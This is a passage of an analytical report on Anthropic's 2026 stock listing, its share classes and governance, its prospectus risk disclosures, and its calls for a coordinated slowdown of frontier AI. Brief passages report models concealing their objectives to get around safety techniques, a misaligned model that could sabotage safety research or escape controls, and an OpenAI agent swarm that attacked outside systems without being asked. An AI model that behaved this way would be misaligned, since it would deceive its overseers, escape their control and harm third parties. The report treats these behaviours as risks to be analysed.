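Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". It could, because businesses prefer a supplier whose models don't embarrass them, safety-minded researchers may accept a job they would refuse elsewhere, and investors and regulators may trust the company more. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

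If restraint earns money, it becomes weaker evidence of principle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied "costly signals", which are statements or actions that the sender would be penalised for going back on. One of the four kinds it describes has "reducible" costs, which the sender bears at the start but can offset later. A sacrifice that improves a company's reputation works in much the same way. Outsiders see the loss when it happens, but the extra customers arrive gradually and are hard to trace to the sacrifice.

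Suppose an act of restraint costs a company c and later brings in b in business, and the company would pay v to keep its principle for its own sake. The company should go ahead if b + v is greater than c, so an observer who sees it go ahead learns only that v is greater than c − b. If b is greater than c, a company that placed no value on the principle would have made the same choice.

In the Pentagon dispute, c was at least the $200 million contract. Goodwill would have covered that within a year if it added about 1% to annual revenue. But Amodei had to decide before he knew how customers would react. Suppose he saw a 10% chance that the designation would drive away a quarter of the company's business revenue for a year. That risk would raise the expected cost by $380 million, to $580 million. If he expected $200 million of goodwill in return, his refusal implies that the principle was worth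 at least $380 million to the company. These odds are invented, but they show why a sacrifice that turned out to be profitable can still have been a sincere risk, and why outsiders can't work out v from the results alone.

The race to the top depends on b being large, but Anthropic's careful acts are the best evidence of its sincerity when b is small. The better the strategy works, the less each careful act reveals about what Anthropic would do if caution stopped being profitable, which is when a promise to slow down matters most.

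The 2022 decision suffers least from this problem. Anthropic didn't announce at the time that it was holding Claude back, and it had no large customer base to impress. However, Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety later took the decision as a sign of Anthropic's commitment. The company was also much smaller then and had far less to lose. If a six-month delay cut sales by a tenth from their third-quarter 2026 level of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion, more than twice what investors had put into it by spring 2023.

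## The 2026 stock market listing, who holds the votes and what investors were told

Anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since 19 November 2026. These new shareholders can lose money when the company holds back a model, but they have almost no say in such decisions. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October and amended several times before the sale, Anthropic explained who does have a say.

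### The five classes of shares

A share normally gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Anthropic separated the two. Only its Class A and Class N shares have any financial value, and it sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Doesn't convert |
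| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Never expires |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | Ends if too few founders remain |
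| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | – |

Selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). At most companies, founders lose some control each time they sell shares to raise money, which gives them a reason to raise less, but Anthropic's founders no longer have that reason.

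The founders also own about 240 million ordinary (Class A) shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth roughly $20 billion. The votes from these shares bring the founders' total to about 55%. A founder could give away 98% of these shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and cast just over half of its general votes.

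Founder control is common among new listings. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused those returns, since the most promising companies are also best placed to insist on it, but the record helps explain why investors accepted Anthropic's terms. The trust and the employees' votes are much more unusual than founder control.

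Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. According to loops, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Founder LLC's votes now normally decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

### Three disputes over how fast to go

If public shareholders wanted Anthropic to release its models faster, they would have to pass a resolution or change the board, because they don't vote on releases. Even with every Class A vote, including the founders' own, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9% if Founder LLC voted against them. Any four of Founder LLC's seven members can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Even without Founder LLC, shareholders couldn't take control of the board, because the trust chooses four of the seven directors.

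Unhappy shareholders could instead sell their shares or sue, but a lawsuit would probably fail. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance it against other interests. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) cites the ruling in arguing that Anthropic's directors could put the public first and withstand a falling share price.

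Now suppose the trustees want a slowdown and the founders oppose it. The trustees can't order one, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. But they can elect four directors who favour a slowdown, and those four can outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to block the election of those directors, because Class F has no vote on the trust's four seats.

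The trustees would therefore win by four votes to three if they have filled every seat and all four directors vote for the slowdown. They can't count on those votes, because directors must use their own judgment. If one of the four changes sides, the slowdown loses by four to three. The board ties if one seat is empty, and the trust still had an empty seat in early October. Before the listing, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

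The directors would also need to hear about the model in time. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

If the founders lost on the board, they could try to curb the trust, but they would need the employees' votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) says the employees' shares carry tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, while Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, overriding the trustees required large majorities of stockholders, including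 outside investors.

The founders would win this dispute if at least four of them agreed and enough employees joined them. Mowshowitz doesn't say what majority of employees they would need. Opponents would need half the employee votes to save the trust under a simple majority rule, but just over a quarter under a three-quarters rule.

Trustees who force a slowdown therefore need the staff on their side, or they may win the board vote and then lose their power to choose the board. There are good reasons to give employees this role. They know the models better than any trustee, and many joined because of the company's safety promises. But they also work for the founders, and a slowdown would probably make their shares worth less. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

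### If the founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC has seven members, so it can always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question if everyone votes. It can deadlock if one member abstains and the other six split evenly, or if an election has several candidates and none gets four votes. In a deadlock, its Class F votes, which are 50.1% of the total, split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A votes split 70% to 30%, for example, the overall result is also 70% to 30%.

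Class A holders, including the founders voting their own shares, then decide the matter. A disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore give outside shareholders power they otherwise lack under this structure. Three founders who wanted faster releases would lose to four who didn't, but if one of the four abstained, outside shareholders could decide the question. They would still control at most three board seats.

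Deadlocks become more likely as founders leave. Six members can split three to three even when all of them vote. When three are left, two can decide how to cast the 50.1%. If membership stays below three for 90 days, Class F disappears and Class A holders decide general matters alone.

The trust would still choose most of the board, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. None of the trustees specializes in AI safety, which will therefore matter more once the founders are gone.

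### The people the structure relies on

The share classes protect management very well from outside shareholders. No activist fund can replace management, and no competitor can buy control on the stock market without the founders' agreement. A Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), describes the new company as insulating Anthropic's leaders from market forces.

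But these protections don't help if the founders misjudge a risk. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but outsiders can't verify this. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five trustees so much responsibility is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped choose the original trustees, which could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Relying on the founders is the same kind of gamble, except that they have more votes and no term limits.

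The founders' wealth could affect their judgment too. If a delay made the share price fall by $10, each founder would lose about $2.4 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so about $1.9 billion of that loss would fall on charities and about $480 million on the founder. Even a founder who wants no more money for themselves therefore has a charitable reason to want a high share price. The same fall would cost Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about $8.5 billion.

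Great wealth may make the founders more willing to delay, because a person with several billion dollars left doesn't need another billion. But an employee with 50,000 shares would lose $500,000, perhaps the price of a house, if the shares fell by $10 each, and might get to vote on curbing the trustees who caused the fall. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but founders and employees who do can overrule them.

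Gadinis thinks a company that regulates itself must do more than protect its directors from the market. It must also choose its principles, apply them to decisions, and monitor and report its failures. He credits Anthropic with the first two, citing its safety policies and its handling of the Mythos model, but thinks it is vulnerable on monitoring. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, he writes, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic is working on an independent evaluator, but until one is established, trustees and directors must rely largely on information from the managers they oversee.

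### What the prospectus told investors about safety

The prospectus opens with a letter from the founders, who write that Anthropic kept back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis compares this with SpaceX's prospectus, filed in June after the company absorbed xAI. That prospectus described the "Unhinged" voice mode of the company's chatbot as a way to give users more flexibility. He thinks the business models differ, since an advertising company benefits from an engaging chatbot, while Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers. Anthropic has also pledged to keep Claude free of advertising.

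Investors could easily accept the sacrifice described in the letter, because the company had held Mythos back for about two months and raised $65 billion in the meantime. A future pause might last much longer and come when a competitor is ahead. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The letter is consistent with his complaint, because it describes a sacrifice the company had already made.

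According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), risk warnings take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's S-1 filing. Anthropic warns that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The risk of extinction gives buyers little reason to pay less for the shares, because selling them would offer no protection from it.

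Anthropic also warns investors about disasters that people would survive, including a catastrophe that could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. It says people could misuse its models for cyberattacks and in biology. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

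The company also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, and Amodei's own reputation among the risks to the business. The founders can therefore expose shareholders to losses by refusing a government's terms, without asking them first.

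Critics disagree about how frank the prospectus is about risk. Nolan considers its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Nolan compares the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders and staff say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether fundraising affects a company's caution, because it shows how Anthropic's message changes when it addresses potential investors.

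The length of the warnings isn't strong evidence for or against candour. A company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, so lawyers include as many risks as they can. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that Anthropic even warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, mainly objects that Anthropic describes these harms as possible costs to its shareholders and leaves out most of the ways they could hurt everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which includes people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm and doctors in Poland whose skills declined when they relied on AI. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions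 the loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

Neither of these examples involved Claude, and it is a little unfair to criticise Anthropic for informing investors in its prospectus, because securities law requires it to. But a public benefit corporation must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe its efforts but not the results. The omission matters for caution because a company can sensibly limit its own losses while accepting a much larger risk to other people, as in the earlier worked example.

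### "Closing the loop" and the 2023 pitch

"Closing the loop" is another name for recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz considers the central plan in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in its 2023 pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would gain a lead no one could catch. It had one of the best models in 2026, yet later that year it warned investors that rivals might overtake it, which it would have had no reason to do if the prediction had come true. With the newer premise, Anthropic in effect admits that leading the market hasn't made it safe from competition.

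The claim about closing the loop is also harder to disprove, because it has no deadline. Anyone could check at the end of 2026 whether the leaders had become impossible to catch, but if the loop hasn't closed by 2028, the company can say that it is still on the way. The premise could nevertheless be right. AI is already doing a growing share of the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has more reason to be careful with its claims in a prospectus than it had in a private pitch, because false statements in a prospectus expose it to lawsuits. The same legal risk tends to make companies overstate their weaknesses, so the warning about losing may be partly exaggerated.

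Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A cautious company most needs to succeed at this work, but it is also some of the most dangerous work it does. A misaligned model doing it could sabotage the research, introduce weaknesses into the training of later models or escape the company's controls. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, calls the filing full of contradictions, and the company's need to succeed at such dangerous work is probably the most serious one.

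Keeping AI systems out of Anthropic's own research would directly interfere with closing the loop, whereas holding a finished model back from customers, as the company did with Mythos, does not. Investors have now heard that Anthropic loses if it fails to close the loop, so a safety measure that restricted AI's role in research would be a much bigger sacrifice than any Amodei listed. The conditional promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not require such a measure.

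### What the sale raised and what Anthropic still owes

The listing was a financial success. The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day of trading. If Anthropic had sold its shares at that day's closing price, it would have received about $13.6 billion more.

Anthropic also gave the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares. Together with the private placement, this brings the total to about $119.5 billion if they buy all of them:

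| Source | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Shares sold by Anthropic in the listing | 79.4 |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 2.0 |
| Private placement | 26.0 |
| Underwriters' option, if they use it in full | 12.2 |
| Total | 119.5 (rounded) |

The company would receive about $117.6 billion of that, before fees. With the $131 billion it already had, it would have roughly $249 billion.

In theory, a company with that much cash doesn't need investors' approval for anything. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion mostly to accounting rules, which required the company to revalue its convertible notes as its share price rose. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) forecasts instead that Anthropic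 will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burns through billions of dollars.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the largest bills are still to come. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The $895.4 billion figure given earlier includes other spending. The cash would cover about 31% of the computing commitments, and the other $551 billion would have to come from revenue or new investors.

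If the payments fell due evenly over eight years, they would come to $100 billion a year, though the real schedule is probably less even. After using all its cash, Anthropic would still need $69 billion a year for computing. If it kept spending 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as in the first half of 2026, its revenue would have to average about $125 billion a year, nearly twice the third-quarter rate. That is plausible for a company whose revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, but growth slowed in the third quarter.

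On these assumptions, Anthropic could survive a pause, though it would be expensive. If a pause halved revenue to $34 billion a year while computing cost $100 billion and other expenses were about $33 billion, the company would lose $99 billion a year and run out of cash in two and a half years. A three-month pause would use only about a tenth of its reserves, so Anthropic can't plausibly say that a short pause would ruin it.

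A longer pause would make Anthropic dependent on investors again. To raise $50 billion, the company would have to sell about 515 million shares at $97 each, or 1.25 billion if the price had fallen to $40. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes in either case. Employees' savings would shrink just as competitors tried to hire them, and Anthropic would be asking for money from the same shareholders whose losses the pause had caused.

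## Calling for a slower frontier while selling shares in 2026

Between early June and the end of November 2026, Anthropic's leaders published three essays asking the AI industry to build more slowly. During the same six months, the company prepared and completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic could have afforded to stop alone for three months, but its leaders instead asked for limits on everyone, and in November they added a delay of about six weeks at Anthropic.

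### Three essays and a petition

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The paper reported that Anthropic was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and warned that full recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic was filing confidentially for its listing at about the same time.

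Clark and Favaro expected Anthropic to join a pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes their other conditions. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each would have to confirm that the others had stopped, and someone would have to decide what starts and ends the pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that none of these arrangements existed. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

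In July, more than 1,200 AI company employees also called for joint limits in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition mentioned earlier.

Dario Amodei used the statement's phrase in September. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Several current employees publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

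In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

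He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. He used "pacing" to mean slowing down enough to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

His sequel appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he outlined a possible US law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

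### What Anthropic does alone

Anthropic committed itself to only one of the September plan's three steps, which was to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside reviewers with employee-like access who check the company's safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps covered limits on the pace of progress. Companies in democratic countries would agree on those limits with help from their governments, and the democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

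In November Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) gives most of the details, quoting a TechCrunch report at length.

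| Step | State in early December 2026 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | In place since the autumn | The evaluators publish reports, but Anthropic can redact them |
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Under way, from November to January | Evaluators inside the company |
| Move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Announced together with the delay | Evaluators who see staffing records, as METR did in the autumn |
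| Fix vulnerabilities, build restricted computing clusters, clean up training data and replace outside software | Work for the period of the delay | Evaluators with security expertise |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | An experiment that starts with the next model that "advances the frontier" | Evaluators who see how staff use the model |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The public has only Amodei's word that Anthropic has postponed it. But Anthropic is now a listed company, and shareholders could sue if he misled them about something this important.

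The delay would have only a modest effect on Anthropic's progress. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that speed, even a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would make 92 weeks of progress at the old rate in the other 46 weeks of the year, about 1.8 times its former annual progress.

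The 14-day wait is an even smaller burden, because it delays the benefit of each new model by only two weeks, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a lab finishes a much better model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research until its successor was ready, so the AI used for that research would always be one generation behind the frontier.

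### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. METR's six people got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. In September, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without the company's editorial control.

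The first big test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

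Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the recent pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

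Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been more informative about pacing than anything else METR might have measured, because a company can move 100 people to safety work and still give nearly all its chips to the next model.

METR also reviewed part of the company's August Risk Report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from her reading of the acceleration report and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic seemed to have already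 crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. It is useful for an outside evaluator to disagree publicly with the company about its own threshold.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close socially to the labs' employees, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government requires their presence. He also predicts that evaluators on lower salaries will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. One member of METR's team did receive a job offer from Anthropic but turned it down, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

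Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, but Accenture, its partner in embedded evaluation, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

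The arrangement is therefore better at informing the public than at stopping Anthropic. An evaluator who saw the company start pretraining early could probably say so, but couldn't prevent it.

### The argument against slowing alone

Clark and Favaro wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. They added that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up during a slowdown.

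Whether a delay changes a lab's rank depends on the size of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led OpenAI by three months, a six-week delay would cut that lead to about seven weeks, while a one-month lead would become a deficit of about two weeks. Against a Chinese lab six months behind, Anthropic would still lead by more than four months. A short delay could therefore change which American company is first, but would not by itself put a Chinese company ahead. OpenAI had also paused some of its own training that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than these figures suggest.

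Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses rough estimates to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall probability is 70%. Quitting would lower it to 60%, so by these estimates Anthropic should not quit.

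The same odds can favor a delay. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three months of safety work cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%. If the work achieves nothing, the overall probability of a good outcome drops from 70% to 68%. But if it raises the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first by more than five percentage points, to above 85%, the delay makes the world safer. If rivals copy the results and gain half as much, an improvement of about three points is enough. The argument is therefore strong against leaving the race but fairly weak against delaying a few months for useful safety work.

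The argument also relies on Anthropic's opinion of itself. With the rivals' odds at 75% instead of 60%, the delay is worthwhile if it improves Anthropic's odds by just 1.25 points. Felstead notes that each frontier lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be more careful than the others.

The argument is weaker for a leader than for a follower. A follower that pauses gives up influence while the frontier keeps moving at the leader's pace. If the leader pauses, the frontier stops until another lab catches up, and the leader keeps first place until then. By this reasoning, Anthropic had a weaker excuse for not pausing in November 2026, when it was first in public rankings, than it had in 2023.

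A leader who pauses uses up its lead, and may need it later. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the smaller a leader's lead, the fewer precautions it can take without falling behind. A lab that expects the most dangerous period to come in 2027 could sensibly save its lead for then. But it can give the same reason every year, and the lead makes people safer only if the lab eventually uses it to be more cautious.

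Anthropic's own conduct counts against the strictest version of the argument against slowing alone. In November it slowed down alone, though the RSP probably didn't require this, since its promises to delay lapse when a careless rival is close. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this tight. Anthropic could apparently wait that long, but the argument does not specify how much longer it could wait.

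### Going first

A company that refuses to slow down until others do weakens its own call for a slowdown. Other labs can't see its intentions and have reason to suspect that it wants them to stop first. Such calls have failed before when the callers gave up nothing themselves. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, but according to Felstead no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

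There is some evidence that one company can make a practice normal by adopting it before a government asks for it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and by mid-October it and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, the OpenAI incident had already alarmed politicians, so Anthropic's example may have contributed little. Admitting evaluators is also a small sacrifice compared with losing months of progress.

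Amodei answers that if labs slow down together, developers would get the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The earlier example supports him, since two labs that both wait keep their even chances. However, Felstead explains that an agreement between competitors to hold back products might illegally restrict output under US antitrust law. This is one reason Amodei wants governments involved.

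Both sides can be right. Only a joint limit could slow the industry by a year or two, because no lab will give up that much alone. But some lab has to make the offer to slow down credible by giving something up before it knows whether the others will follow. The six-week delay is a small offer of this kind.

### What a believer in the winner-take-all premise would do

For most of 2026, Anthropic's public position was that it would not slow down alone but would support limits on everyone. A company that cared only about winning, and believed second place was worth almost nothing, might well take the same position. It would refuse to slow down alone because it would then lose, but limits on everyone would do little to hurt its chances. If it was already ahead, it might welcome them, since they would help it stay there.

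The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that cared only about safety and found itself in a prisoner's dilemma would take the same position. An observer can tell the two kinds of company apart only by what they do when slowing down alone is costly. Halving the cost of the three-month delay in the worked example puts a six-week delay at roughly $45 billion if second place is worth little and $10 billion if it is worth a lot. A company that believed the premise and cared only about winning would not have accepted either loss. So Anthropic doubts the premise, cares about something besides winning, or expected to lose much less than six weeks of progress.

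The premise also helps explain an apparent contradiction between the essays and the prospectus. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it expected to lose if it failed to achieve it. In November Amodei asked for a law to prevent the full version. The three statements are consistent if Anthropic mainly fears that a rival will achieve recursive self-improvement while it holds back. A law that stopped everyone would remove that danger. Without one, Anthropic will try to achieve it, as it has told its shareholders.

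### Marketing or protection for incumbents

Suspicion of these calls began with the June essay. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. In November, METR found that the company had roughly doubled its pace, which gave his view some support. AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline that mentioned the calls for a slowdown.

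Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that every proposal in the September plan benefits Anthropic, which wants governments to require practices it has already adopted.

The cost of those practices does favour large companies. Anthropic's $1 billion for evaluation comes to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of revenue at its third-quarter rate. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for California's SB 53, $200 million would be 40% of revenue. Complying with a law would surely cost a small developer less than that, because Anthropic's money is meant to build up the whole field, but it would still weigh more on a smaller company.

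Other parts of Amodei's proposal are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Large companies usually want one national rule that replaces stricter state laws and shields them from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states go further in most areas, and says compliance should not protect AI companies from liability. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. Critics can point to the leaked draft bill that Nathan Calvin complained about, which would have overridden parts of state law. The November essay takes a better position than that draft, but it has not yet been tested in negotiations in Congress.

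A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the delay was real. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' public support for him make whistleblowing more plausible at Anthropic than at most companies.

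Anthropic would have announced the delay to its next model before the sale if it had wanted to impress buyers of its shares. But a delay can also worry buyers, and announcing this one afterwards protected the offer price, whether or not anyone intended it to. Amodei described the decision as recent. If the company made it before 19 November, people bought into the listing without knowing that the model would be late.

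Marketing is a poor explanation for Anthropic moving more than 100 technical staff away from the work that keeps it ahead, though it probably explains part of how the company presents these steps. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if it needed to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the security work is unfinished in January and OpenAI has a stronger model on sale by then, a second delay would cost Anthropic far more than the first, and its new shareholders would see the loss in the share price.

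## OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, two other ways to fund a safety mission

OpenAI has tried to combine a safety mission with outside money since before Anthropic existed, and it has changed its legal structure twice in the process. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, tried to avoid conflict between its mission and its funding by not selling any products.

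### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit and said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the following few years.

OpenAI was worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

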